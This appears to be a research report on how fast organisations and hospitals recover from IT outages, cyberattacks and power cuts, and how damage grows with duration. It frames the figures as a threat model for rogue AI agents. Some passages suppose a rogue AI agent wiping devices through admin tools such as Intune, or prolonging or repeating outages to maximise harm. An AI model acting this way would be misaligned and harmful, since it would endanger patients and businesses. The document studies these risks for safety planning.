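| 9 October | 13 | 27% |
| 17 October | 21 | about 50% |
| 23 October | 27 | 63% |
| 30 December | 95 | 100% |

The fire had directly damaged only 96 of these systems. None of the 96 had a duplicate server ready to take over, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Many of the other systems had to wait while specialist firms took equipment apart and cleaned out the dust.

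Poor planning also delayed recovery. Financial News' *BAI* (2026), which covers the same audit, reports that the centre had set no target recovery times and began with the most heavily damaged computer rooms, regardless of which systems ran in them. Of the 58 systems that should have been restored first, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, almost six times the centre's estimate of 59.7 billion.

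The last row of the table doesn't show that some data were lost permanently. About 125,000 officials had used a shared storage service called G-Drive, and the fire destroyed all 858 terabytes on it. An official said in The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* that nobody had backed it up because it was large, low-performance storage. The government believed that another system still held final reports and approvals. By the end of December, it had announced that all 709 systems were working, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. But the files on G-Drive were still gone, so the recovery curve for stored data never got back to 100%.

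UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, lost its systems in May 2024 because a Google employee had left a form field blank when setting up the fund's private cloud a year earlier, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). The software filled in a one-year term by default, and when the year ended it deleted the cloud without warning anyone. UniSuper had spread its systems across two locations as a precaution, but the software deleted both, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*.

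UniSuper's backups were outside the deleted environment, some in Google's separate storage service and some with another provider. Engineers used them to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that members could not use the fund's online services for nine days. UniSuper declared everything restored on 15 May.

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) is a less certain example, because its long stoppage may not have involved destroyed data. After a cyberattack at the start of September 2025, JLR shut down its own computer systems worldwide, and its factories stopped. On 25 September, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) announced that the company had more capacity to pay suppliers and that its parts warehouse was returning to operation. Engine and battery production resumed on 8 October, as JLR (2025)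 had announced the day before, and car production followed. All plants were running again by mid-October, though probably at limited output, according to Autocar's *Production at all JLR plants now back online following cyber attack*.

*Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, 2025) reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that assesses cyber events, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion and did not expect full recovery until January 2026. JLR said it was working with investigators "to ensure we restart in a safe and secure manner", so it probably spent some of the five weeks without production making sure the attackers were gone. Maersk had a smaller version of this problem. Deloitte had to advise it on how to stop the worm from reinfecting machines as staff rebuilt them.

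### A wiper attack without malware

On 11 March 2026, attackers wiped tens of thousands of employee devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. They used no malware, according to *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026). A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers had used Microsoft Intune, which IT departments use to manage company laptops and phones. Intune has a command for remotely erasing lost devices, and the attackers apparently sent it to every connected device. Employees who had work email on their own phones reportedly lost the contents of those too. Handala, a pro-Palestinian hacking group, claimed responsibility and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems.

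Stryker's products kept working, but customers had to order through sales representatives because electronic ordering was down. By 19 March, Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) described the attack as contained. MassDevice reports that electronic ordering and most manufacturing were back by late March, and that on 9 April, 29 days after the attack, the company told the US securities regulator its factories were fully operational. The attack hurt Stryker's first-quarter results, but the company expected no material effect on its full-year forecast.

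An attacker with an administrator's access can destroy data on a large scale with tools the victim already owns. The attackers who hit Stryker didn't need to find a flaw in Windows or write a worm, so a rogue AI agent would need less skill to do the same.

### What separated days from months

| Case | Early recovery | Later recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | Servers and PCs reinstalled: 10 days | Most global applications: 4 weeks. Business fully back: 3 months |
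| UniSuper, 2024 | Online services: 9 days | All services: about 2 weeks at most |
| JLR, 2025 | Parts warehouse returning to full operation: 24 days. First production: 37 days | Full recovery: 4 months or more (forecast) |
| South Korea, 2025 | Half of systems: 21 days | All systems: 95 days. G-Drive files: never |
| Stryker, 2026 | Ordering and most manufacturing: 2 to 3 weeks | Fully operational: 29 days |

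Backups made the clearest difference. UniSuper had backups and was back in days after losing its whole private cloud, whereas G-Drive's data could not be recovered because it had none. But backups only help if whatever destroys the originals can't reach them. UniSuper's second location and Maersk's 149 other directory servers also held copies, which were lost because the same command or worm reached them too.

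Without the drive from Ghana, Maersk would still have had its data, but it would have had to reconstruct by hand its record of users and what each could access. Banks estimated that the drive saved as much as four weeks. If all of that delay had come before the main rebuild was finished, the rebuild would have taken about 38 days instead of ten.

Access to people and equipment explains much of the remaining speed. Banks had a staff of 2,000 and said that Deloitte and IBM sent another 10,000 people, though Deloitte mentions only about 130 for its own team. Companies that NotPetya had missed lent Maersk their cloud engineers. Even so, when Banks's team wanted to send out the new software on USB sticks, no shop had enough. Microsoft's chief executive told Banks that his call for help was not the first that day. Maersk needed 45,000 new PCs, and it recovered as fast as it did partly because most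 other large companies did not need the same engineers and PCs that week.

Money and staff were not enough in South Korea, where the government said it had mobilised everyone available. Officials had no duplicate servers to switch to and no agreed order of repair. The five cases are too few to estimate how many days each of these things saves. They are also probably not typical, because companies are more willing to describe a recovery that went well. The World Economic Forum presents Maersk as a model for others.

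Maersk's recovery was partly luck. The offline data backups were good practice, and so was the decision to rebuild at once, which Banks thinks saved eight to ten days. The directory survived by luck, but its survival was perhaps not very unlikely. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of the 150 servers had an independent 1% chance of being offline throughout the attack. The chance that at least one would escape is then 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. If the chance for each server were 0.1%, it would be 14%. Such luck is therefore much more likely for a company with offices in many places with unreliable electricity than for one that keeps all its servers in well-run data centres.

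The server in Ghana survived partly because NotPetya did its damage within hours. Halstead and Righetti point out that attackers can delay a worm's destructive part until it has infected many machines. If NotPetya had spread quietly for a week first, it would probably have reached the server as soon as the power came back.

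## What happened to patients when hospitals lost their computers?

Hospitals that lose their computers usually stay open. Staff go back to paper, treat the most urgent cases first, and send other patients elsewhere or ask them to wait. In the first week of a ransomware attack, American hospitals have on average treated about four-fifths of their usual number of patients, close to the share of freight that Maersk carried without its IT. But some patients, unlike shipping containers, can't wait a week.

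### Working on paper

A hospital's computers carry information between the people who treat a patient. The electronic record lists allergies, medicines and past illnesses, the laboratory system takes orders for blood tests and returns the results, and the imaging system lets a surgeon see a scan taken on another floor. When these systems fail, staff have to carry the information themselves.

In May 2021 ransomware hit the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, describes staff taking handwritten test requests to the laboratory and entering them manually, which caused delays and made errors more likely. One hospital could not look up its own appointments, so it could only deal with patients who brought their letters. A surgeon rang a family doctor to find a patient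 who had already had the operation.

Paper records cannot easily replace a computer that has planned a patient's treatment. Radiotherapy, for example, is given over many sessions, and staff need the plan and the record of earlier sessions to continue safely. The review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes how a cyberattack interrupted the treatment of five Irish cancer patients, which risked giving their tumours time to regrow. In other attacks, clinicians lost their chemotherapy software and had to reconstruct doses from memory.

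Hospitals cope with the slower work by taking fewer patients. They postpone planned operations and go on "diversion", which means asking ambulances to take patients to other emergency departments. PwC found that the Irish services best able to carry on were arguably those that still kept paper records. Much of the burden fell on staff who were already tired from the pandemic. *A resilient workforce*, a study of staff during the attack, concludes that their efforts made up for the system's lack of resilience, possibly with lasting effects on their wellbeing.

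### Four months in Ireland

The attackers got in on 18 March 2021, when someone at the HSE opened a malicious Excel file. They spent eight weeks moving through the network before they started encrypting it on 14 May. An HSE manager told PwC that the encryption had affected 80% of the organisation's IT environment. To stop the ransomware from spreading, the HSE switched off all its systems, including unaffected ones. That morning, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services.

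After a month, the HSE had decrypted about 47% of its servers and restored about 51% of its applications. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, it had recovered all its servers and 99% of its applications.

Even that recovery had the attackers' help. The Irish government refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million, but on 20 May the attackers posted a link to a working decryption key anyway. Until then the HSE had been trying to restore its systems from backups, mostly on disks and tapes. PwC judged it highly likely that recovery without the key would have taken considerably longer, and that the HSE would have lost a significant amount of data. If a rogue AI agent used a wiper, there would be no key to recover the data with.

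Besides the decryption work, a security firm had to check each affected hospital for traces of the attackers before the hospital could reconnect, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). Hospitals regained their internal systems first, then limited internet access, and finally normal access. The last of them finished in September. Some hospitals with little or no damage of their own were also disrupted, because the HSE had cut off the national systems they relied on.

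PwC thought the attack could have been much worse. The attackers used fairly well-known techniques, did not target medical devices, and did not use malware that spread by itself or destroyed data on a large scale. A more capable attacker could have targeted those devices or used such malware.

### Four months in London

On 3 June 2024 a criminal group attacked the computer systems of Synnovis, which tests blood and tissue samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Hospitals there and their emergency departments stayed open, but they could get very few blood tests. NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024) and its later updates record the recovery of the two most affected hospital groups, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'. The laboratory figures cover all of south-east London.

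| Week after the attack | Laboratory capacity | Planned procedures postponed | Hospital appointments postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 814 | 900 |
| 2 | 30% | 383 | 1,301 |
| 3 | 45% | 205 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 54% | 136 | 1,517 |
| 5 | 54% | 100 | 1,286 |
| 8 | – | 52 | 1,074 |
| 9 | – | 20 | 578 |
| 16 | – | 5 | 6 |

In these provisional counts, postponed procedures fell by about half each week at first, while postponed appointments kept rising until the fourth week. Synnovis restored systems in order of clinical priority, and in the first week it reserved half of its small capacity for the two hospital groups. These priorities gave the patients with the most urgent needs a shorter outage than everyone else, although they did not make any repairs faster.

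NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) reports that services were near normal by late September. By then, the two hospital groups had postponed 10,152 appointments and 1,710 procedures. The blood transfusion systems were still down 16 weeks after the attack. Without them, hospitals had trouble matching blood to patients and relied more on type O, the safest to give when blood can't be matched. BTW Media reports that the affected hospitals' use of O-negative blood rose by 94%, according to the national blood service, and contributed to a national shortage.

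### Deaths that investigators linked to an attack

In June 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that the cyberattack had contributed to a patient's death during the Synnovis disruption, according to Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025). The hospital's investigation found "several contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* reports. The patient might have died even with a prompt result.

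Earlier NHS data obtained by Bloomberg listed two cases of major harm from the attack, 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of minor harm. Claims Journal's *NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (2025) explains that "major" meant long-term or permanent damage, or a shorter life. These numbers are small compared with the nearly 12,000 postponed appointments and procedures. They are probably too low, because staff can record a case only if they notice that the attack contributed to the harm, and a delayed diagnosis may not cause visible harm for years.

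Ireland has no comparable count. PwC blamed incomplete records and the difficulty of separating the attack's effects from those of the pandemic and staff shortages. A year later the state auditor wrote that nobody had yet determined the long-term effect on patient care.

### Did more patients die than usual?

Statistics can reveal deaths that no individual investigation would attribute to an attack. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) built a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals and linked it to bills from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The database has 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021, affecting 163 hospitals, according to an earlier working paper of the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay).

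After a ransomware attack, the number of patients fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to a paper's abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%.

The economists concentrated on patients who were already in a hospital bed when staff discovered the attack, because an attack changes who is admitted afterwards. In the working paper, 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance in the first week, and a smaller share of admissions were for heart attacks, strokes and sepsis. If the sickest patients go elsewhere, a hospital's death rate can fall while its care gets worse, so simply comparing death rates before and during an attack could mislead.

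But the people in hospital on any given day are sicker than the average patient, because those who recover quickly have gone home. The economists dealt with this by comparing two gaps:

- At attacked hospitals, they compared the death rate of patients who were in hospital on the day of the attack with that of patients who had left during the previous five weeks.
- They made the same comparison, for the same dates, at similar hospitals in other parts of the state that had not been attacked.

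Neprash and colleagues report in their appendix that, before any adjustment for age or illness, the gap in death rates was 2.8 percentage points at the comparison hospitals and 4.0 at the attacked ones, so the attack appears to have added about 1.2 points. With adjustments, the estimate was 1.27 points, or about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. It was 1.40 points when they instead compared the attacked hospitals with ones that criminals attacked later.

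This result is more believable because adjusting for patients' characteristics hardly changes it, so differences between patients probably don't explain it. The attacked hospitals were larger and had slightly higher death rates to begin with, but the second comparison group, made up of hospitals that criminals also chose, gives a similar result. The effect also seems to grow with the severity of the attack. In the working paper, it was 1.3 to 1.9 points for the 31 attacks in which news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, and about 2.2 points for Black patients.

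The 1.27-point estimate is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.44, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points, or from a tenth to more than a half in relative terms. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimate only slightly, to 1.15 points, but makes it less certain.

The estimate also depends on the choice of comparison hospitals. In the working paper, the comparison group was all eligible hospitals in the same state, without matching them to the attacked ones, and the increase was only 0.77 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Matching is a reasonable improvement, but the result changed enough between versions to deserve some caution.

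The 34% figure can also mislead. It is the 1.27-point increase divided by an average death rate of 3.7%, and most of the patients in that average had already gone home. Patients still in hospital had a higher risk of dying even without an attack, perhaps around 6%, judging by the gap at the comparison hospitals. Relative to that risk, the increase is closer to a fifth or a quarter, though the number of extra deaths is the same.

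The working paper's results show no clear increase in deaths within 30 days, which include deaths after leaving hospital. This is harder to explain away. The attacks may have changed where people died, for example because hospitals without working computers were slower to move dying patients to a hospice. Or some patients may have died a few weeks earlier than they would have otherwise. But the 30-day estimate, 0.17 points with a standard error of 0.51, is too imprecise to settle the matter, since it is compatible with both no effect and an increase of a full point.

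Nobody appears to have repeated the study with other patients. The nearest thing to a check is *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019). It found that infected English hospitals had 6% fewer admissions and cancelled 13,500 appointments, but that mortality didn't change. This doesn't contradict the American result, because Marcus Hutchins activated WannaCry's kill switch on the first day, and most of the American attacks probably lasted much longer.

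Ransomware has probably killed some hospital patients. The number is uncertain but small. An early version of the American study estimated 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over six years, according to Paubox's *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase*. That is less than one death per attack, though the true total would be higher because the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance or none.

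### The hospitals next door

One reason for the low death toll is that patients could go to other hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found that during an attack, emergency visits fell sharply at the attacked hospital but did not change across the whole hospital market. Nearby hospitals had taken in nearly all the missing patients.

In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied how an attack on one hospital system affected emergency departments nearby. The ransomware hit Scripps Health on 1 May 2021 and disrupted it for four weeks. Scripps's four hospitals in San Diego County had more than 1,300 beds and handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The researchers counted patients at two emergency departments belonging to another hospital system in the four weeks before the attack, the four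 weeks of disruption and the four weeks after.

| At the two neighbouring departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Typical wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Patients who left before seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Neighbouring hospitals were under strain, but they coped. Stroke patients still got brain scans as quickly as before, although there were twice as many stroke patients. Hospitals across the county turned ambulances away for a combined 47 hours a day, up from a typical 27.

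The study had no comparison group elsewhere, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the attack. Daily visits stayed high once Scripps had recovered, which suggests some of the 15% increase had other causes, perhaps the season or the easing of the pandemic. Ambulance arrivals fell back much more clearly. During the attack they were 35% higher than before it and 23% higher than after it, so ambulance diversion probably explains much of that rise.

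Neprash and colleagues found that crowding at neighbouring hospitals caused no detectable increase in deaths among patients already there when the attack began. They estimated an increase of 0.13 points at hospitals in the same market, with a standard error of 0.15, so an average increase as large as the one at attacked hospitals is unlikely. But an average over all patients could hide harm to the few for whom a delay of minutes matters. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms* cites a study by Pham and colleagues of cardiac arrests at hospitals near an attacked one, in which the share of patients who survived in good condition fell from 40% to 4.5%. The drop is alarming, but it must rest on very few patients, since one survivor out of 22 would give 4.5%.

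### When the neighbours fail too

The more hospitals fail together, the more extra patients each remaining hospital has to treat. Suppose attacked hospitals turn away 20% of their patients, roughly what the American study found, and the remaining hospitals share these patients evenly. If attacked hospitals normally treat a share *a* of the region's patients, the extra load on the others, as a fraction of their normal load, is 0.2*a*/(1 − *a*).

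| Share of the region's care at attacked hospitals | Extra patients at the others |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 180% |
| 100% | No hospital left to take them |

The first row is close to San Diego's situation, where neighbouring hospitals were already visibly crowded. The calculation understates crowding at the nearest hospitals because it assumes that patients spread out evenly. It also overstates how many patients would be turned away, because attacked hospitals would keep more of them if they knew there was nowhere to send them. Those patients would then be treated in a hospital working on paper, which is where Neprash and colleagues found extra deaths. Because their estimate comes from conditions that would not hold in a regional failure, it could be well below the increase in deaths that such a failure would cause.

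The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 affected many hospitals at once. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a system, built before the failure, that checks every few hours whether hospitals' internet-connected services respond. On the day of the failure, 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with data, or 34%, showed disruptions. The researchers judged that 239 of the 1,098 affected services they examined bore directly on patient care. These included access to health records and scans, and systems for monitoring unborn babies.

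Of the hospital outages that the researchers timed by scanning network addresses, 58% ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than two days. Recovery was much slower across all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, which took six days to reach 97%. Hospitals may have repaired their most important servers first, and the scans could not detect most of the ordinary computers on wards and desks.

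The study measured only computers, so it can't show whether any patients died. A service that seemed to be down from outside might still have worked inside the hospital, and most hospitals in the sample used one brand of record software. Even so, the study suggests that a third of a country's hospitals can lose some of their systems on the same day without a lasting collapse, if most get them back by evening. It provides little evidence about what would happen if those systems were still down three weeks later.

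Ireland is the only one of these cases in which a whole country's public hospitals lost shared systems for weeks. Emergency care continued, and the ambulance service was unaffected. But all five public radiotherapy centres had to stop treatment in the first days, so none could take another's patients. The HSE arranged for urgent patients to go to private hospitals, whose machines still worked. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* describes the private sector as of major importance during and after the attack.

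## How does damage grow as an outage lasts longer?

Studies of power cuts suggest that losses grow less than proportionally with time for the first two weeks or so, which would make a two-week outage less than fourteen times as bad as a one-day outage. But half of the cybersecurity experts surveyed by two insurance-industry firms in 2025 expected losses from a cloud outage to grow more than proportionally within the first five days. The growth rate matters for rogue AI agents because an adaptive attacker would do much of its harm by making outages last longer.

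### Putting a price on lost service

To get the damage from a recovery curve, we multiply the missing service at each moment by what it is worth and add up the results:

*D* = ∫ *L*(*t*) · (1 − *p*(*t*)) d*t*

*D* is the total damage in dollars, and 1 − *p*(*t*) is the share of normal service missing at time *t*. *L*(*t*) is what a day with no service would cost at that stage of the outage. The integral runs from the failure to full restoration.

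The invented company that took five days to repair 600 computers lost one and a half days of work. If a day without any computers always costs the company $1 million, the damage is $1.5 million. With half as many technicians, the repair would take ten days and the damage would double to $3 million.

Now suppose that a day without computers costs $1 million at first and $400,000 more with each day that passes, so that *L*(*t*) = 1 + 0.4*t* in millions. The missing share falls steadily from 60% to zero during the five-day repair, so

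*D* = ∫₀⁵ (1 + 0.4*t*) · 0.6(1 − *t*/5) d*t* = 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5

or $2.5 million. The same calculation for the ten-day repair gives $7 million, so doubling the recovery time now multiplies the damage by 2.8.

In practice, some costs arrive at the moment of failure, however short the outage. NREL, an American energy laboratory, gives lost data and damaged machinery as examples. Other costs appear only after service is back, as when Merck was still losing sales months after NotPetya. *Measuring Economic Resilience to Disasters* (Rose, 2018) separates property damage, which happens when the disaster strikes, from business interruption, the loss of goods and services that continues until the economy has recovered or settled at a "new normal". Business interruption depends on how people respond, so it is harder to measure, and *L*(*t*) can rise or fall during an outage.

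### Why losses can speed up

Most organisations have reserves that hide the damage at first. A hospital with a generator can carry on until the fuel runs out, and a shop whose card machine has failed can take cash until its customers run out of it. Staff can work double shifts for a few days, but not for a month. Hospitals can postpone some surgery, but a patient who could safely wait in the first week may need it urgently by the fourth.

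When a reserve runs out, the loss per day can jump. NREL describes a business that is most at risk after four hours without power, when its refrigerated goods begin to spoil. *Estimates of the Economic Impacts of Long-Duration, Widespread Power Disruptions* (Baik, LaCommare and colleagues, 2025), a study of Puerto Rico, cites earlier research that also attributes such jumps to failures spreading between kinds of infrastructure and a shortage of resources for the recovery.

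Households have reserves too, some much smaller than others. *Power Outage Economics Tool* (Larsen, Carvallo and colleagues, 2024) modelled power cuts in the Chicago area. Households earning over $100,000 a year generally lost a larger share of their consumption in a one-day outage than those earning under $50,000, but the lower-income group lost a larger share in a 14-day outage. The researchers suspect that better-off families would leave and spend their money somewhere with electricity.

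### Why losses can slow down

People also get better at working around an outage, and some workarounds are only worthwhile in a long one. In the survey behind the Chicago model, 54% of large commercial and industrial customers expected to shut down during a one-day power cut, but only 31% during a 14-day one. The share that would rent a generator rose from 10% to 26%. Among small and medium-sized businesses, the share expecting to shut down fell from 49% to 39%.

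Moving elsewhere can save even more. REMI's *Modeling Economic Resilience to Disasters* (2019), a presentation by Rose and Dan Wei, uses the 1,100 firms in the World Trade Center as an example. If the attacks of 11 September 2001 had put all the firms in the area out of business, the lost output would have been $43 billion. But 95% of the 1,100 firms survived by relocating, which took most businesses two to four months, and the loss was about $12 billion. Relocation therefore avoided about 72% of the possible loss, and instant relocation by every firm would have avoided all of it.

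Companies can also do some of the lost work later if customers are willing to wait. Economists call this production recapture, which the presentation defines as making up lost production through overtime or extra shifts.

*Zero Energy Day*, by Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, uses electricity data and transaction records to measure how much lost economic activity Chile recovered after a nationwide blackout in February 2025. Activity fell by 35% on the day of the blackout, but later days made up half of that loss. The University of Chicago, where Ito teaches, puts the loss at $70 million on the day itself and $36 million after four days of catching up. Car sales fell by 60% on the day, but later purchases reduced the net loss to 8.5%. Supermarket sales fell by only 25% on the day, but the net loss was larger, at 15.5%, because people don't make up for missed meals by eating more later.

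Recapture probably works much less well after a long outage. Suppose, as an invented example, that a factory can produce 25% more than usual once it reopens, and that its customers will wait 20 days for late orders. In those 20 days it can make up five days' production. If the outage lasts up to five days, the factory pays for overtime but loses no sales. If it lasts 30 days, the factory loses 25 days' sales. Each day of the outage stops the same amount of production, but the factory can't make up any days after the fifth. Someone who studied only short outages could easily miss this and conclude that losses grow slowly.

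The cyberattacks on Merck and Stryker suggest that large companies can make up for or absorb quite long disruptions. Even after weeks without electronic ordering, Stryker expected no material effect on its full-year forecast. Both companies sell products that hospitals still need a month later, so, like car dealers, they can make up delayed sales more easily than supermarkets can.

### What experts expected of a five-day cloud outage

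The expert survey is more pessimistic. CyberCube and Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* summarises the answers of 93 cybersecurity experts. CyberCube models cyber risks for insurers, and Munich Re insures insurance companies. The respondents said that losing their most critical cloud provider for one day would probably cause "a financial loss equal to 1% of their yearly revenue". According to ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests*, half the respondents expected a five-day outage to cause at least seven times that loss.

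Suppose that losses grow as a power of time, so that an outage of *T* days costs *T*ᵏ times as much as a one-day outage. If five days cost seven times as much as one, then 5ᵏ = 7, and *k* = ln 7 / ln 5 ≈ 1.21. Because *k* is above 1, losses grow somewhat faster than in proportion to time. A 30-day outage would then cost 30¹·²¹ ≈ 61 times as much as a one-day outage. If one day costs 1% of annual revenue, 30 days would cost 61% of it, although 30 days is only 8% of a year.

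This projection is fragile. Half the respondents gave a multiple of seven or more, so the other half gave a lower one, and small differences at five days become enormous at 30:

| Cost of five days, relative to one | Exponent | Projected loss after 30 days, as a share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.68 | 10% |
| 5 times | 1.00 | 30% |
| 7 times | 1.21 | 61% |
| 10 times | 1.43 | 130% |

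The choice of a power law also matters, because many other curves pass through the same two points. A straight line through 1% on day one and 7% on day five reaches about 45% on day 30, while an exponential curve through the same points exceeds a million per cent by then.

A constant loss of 1% of annual revenue per day would reach 30% after thirty days, nearly half of the 61%, so the estimate for the first day matters at least as much as the exponent. That estimate looks high, because it means a one-day outage loses nearly four days' revenue. The experts may have included repair costs, penalties and customers who never return, but neither published summary breaks the loss down. Merck's losses from NotPetya were much smaller, at under 1% of a year's sales, not counting repairs.

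A company that sells nothing for 30 days misses 8% of its annual revenue. To lose 61%, it would have to lose another 53% through extra costs or customers who stay away after service returns. That could happen to a company with little cash, and one that went bankrupt might lose more. But an average loss of 61% across companies is hard to believe, especially if some make up the missed sales later.

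The respondents' five-day figure also calls for caution, because it is a guess about something they had probably never seen. CyberCube and Munich Re wanted expert judgement where data were scarce or missing, and ASIS International reports that they asked respondents to consider extreme outcomes as well as averages. The respondents, many of them from large American organisations, thought cloud outages of more than 72 hours unlikely.

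### What studies of power cuts found

Power cuts are far more common than long IT outages, and researchers have spent decades asking businesses how much power cuts cost them. Most of this evidence is businesses' estimates for hypothetical power cuts, but the respondents at least know their own costs.

Larsen, Carney and Eto (2026), in *ICE Calculator 2*, analysed about 5,000 responses from American businesses and other organisations. They estimated that an interruption costs the average customer $548 if it lasts up to five minutes, $3,571 if it lasts two hours, $7,708 if it lasts eight hours and $13,878 if it lasts 24 hours. These figures exclude lost production that the customer expects to make up. A 24-hour interruption lasts 12 times as long as a two-hour one but costs less than four times as much. This is probably partly because businesses are often closed during the last hours of a 24-hour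 outage. The researchers warn that they did not design the surveys for outages longer than a day.

In the Chicago study's model, a power outage across the whole area reduces economic output by $2.2 billion if it lasts one day, $4.3 billion if it lasts three days and $17.1 billion if it lasts 14. All three figures are within 4% of a fixed loss of $1.1 billion plus $1.1 billion for each day, so the first day costs about twice as much as each later day.

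The Chicago figures also make the cloud experts' estimate for the first day look too high. One day without any electricity costs the region 1.3% of three months' output, only slightly more than it produces in a normal day. The experts expected the first day without one cloud provider to cost a company nearly four days' revenue.

Because each outage has a high starting cost, an attacker that repeatedly took a system down and let it recover could do more damage than one that kept it down. By the rule above, 14 separate one-day outages would cost about $31 billion, nearly twice as much as one 14-day outage, provided that business returned to normal in between. The effect would shrink if people learned to prepare, as they have in Puerto Rico. Baik and colleagues found that familiarity had made short power cuts less disruptive there.

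The Puerto Rico study is the main evidence that losses eventually accelerate. It estimates the cost of a power cut across the whole territory at $1 billion for one day, $5 billion for 14 days and $29 billion for 30. A 14-day outage therefore costs only five times as much as a one-day outage, but roughly doubling the length from 14 days to 30 raises the cost almost sixfold.

Much of that late jump comes from the exponential curve that the researchers fitted to businesses' answers, since such a curve always accelerates. They chose it partly because it fit the answers and partly because earlier studies had led them to expect acceleration. The answers rise less steeply than the curve. Between 14 and 30 days, the median cost rises from $13,000 to $33,000 for small and medium-sized businesses, and from $180,000 to $520,000 for large businesses and public bodies. Both medians grow by a larger factor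 than the outage's length, which gives some support for acceleration but not for a sixfold rise in the typical customer's costs.

The longer outages in the scenarios also covered larger areas. The one-day outage affected a single neighbourhood, the 14-day outage a whole region and the 30-day outage all of Puerto Rico. Respondents may have given higher figures for 30 days because they imagined having nowhere nearby to buy fuel or move their business, and the survey can't separate the effect of area from the effect of time.

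| Evidence | Durations compared | Time multiplied by | Cost multiplied by | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses, power cut | 2 to 24 hours | 12 | 3.9 | 0.55 |
| Chicago area, lost output | 1 to 14 days | 14 | 7.8 | 0.78 |
| Puerto Rico, fitted total | 1 to 14 days | 14 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Puerto Rico, fitted total | 14 to 30 days | 2.1 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Puerto Rico, median smaller business | 14 to 30 days | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
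| Cloud experts | 1 to 5 days | 5 | 7 or more (half of respondents) | 1.21 or more |

### Are there thresholds?

A single site does have thresholds, and they are often easy to find in advance, for example by checking how much fuel a generator holds or how long a cold store stays cold. NREL's four-hour limit is one such threshold, and users of its calculator enter the figures for their own buildings.

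For a whole economy, researchers mostly assume thresholds. Baik and colleagues write that costs accelerate "beyond a certain threshold", and their results include a turning point at 26 days. That is only the point where the Puerto Rico estimate crosses the one from the US disaster agency FEMA, which values lost electricity at $214 per person per day, however long the outage lasts. The Puerto Rico estimate is higher than FEMA's for one day, lower between days two and 26, and higher again after that. No one observed a reserve running out on day 26. The fitted curve can't continue for long, because if costs kept growing 5.8-fold every 16 days, a 60-day outage would cost nearly $800 billion, several times what Puerto Rico produces in a year.

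A power cut stops lights, lifts and refrigerators as well as computers, so its first days are probably worse than those of an IT outage. But a business without power can resume much of its normal work by renting a generator. There is no rental replacement for a company's customer records, and the cloud experts considered it unfeasible to move to another provider during an outage. The workarounds that kept losses down in the Chicago study would therefore help less in an IT outage, and losses could grow closer to proportionally with time. For the first two weeks, it is more defensible to assume a large initial cost plus a roughly constant cost per day than an exponent of 1.21. For outages of a month or more, the data are too poor to support any exponent.

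## How does damage grow when many organisations depend on the same system?

A company that loses its computers alone can hire technicians, buy new machines and send urgent customers to a competitor. When a thousand companies lose their computers on the same day, they compete for the same technicians and machines, and their competitors may be down too. Correlated dependence means that many organisations rely on the same software, supplier or network, so they fail together. It makes the worst outages far more damaging, even if failures are no more common on average.

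### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 0.1% chance of losing its computers on any given day. Each company would lose its computers about once every three years, and on average one company would lose them each day.

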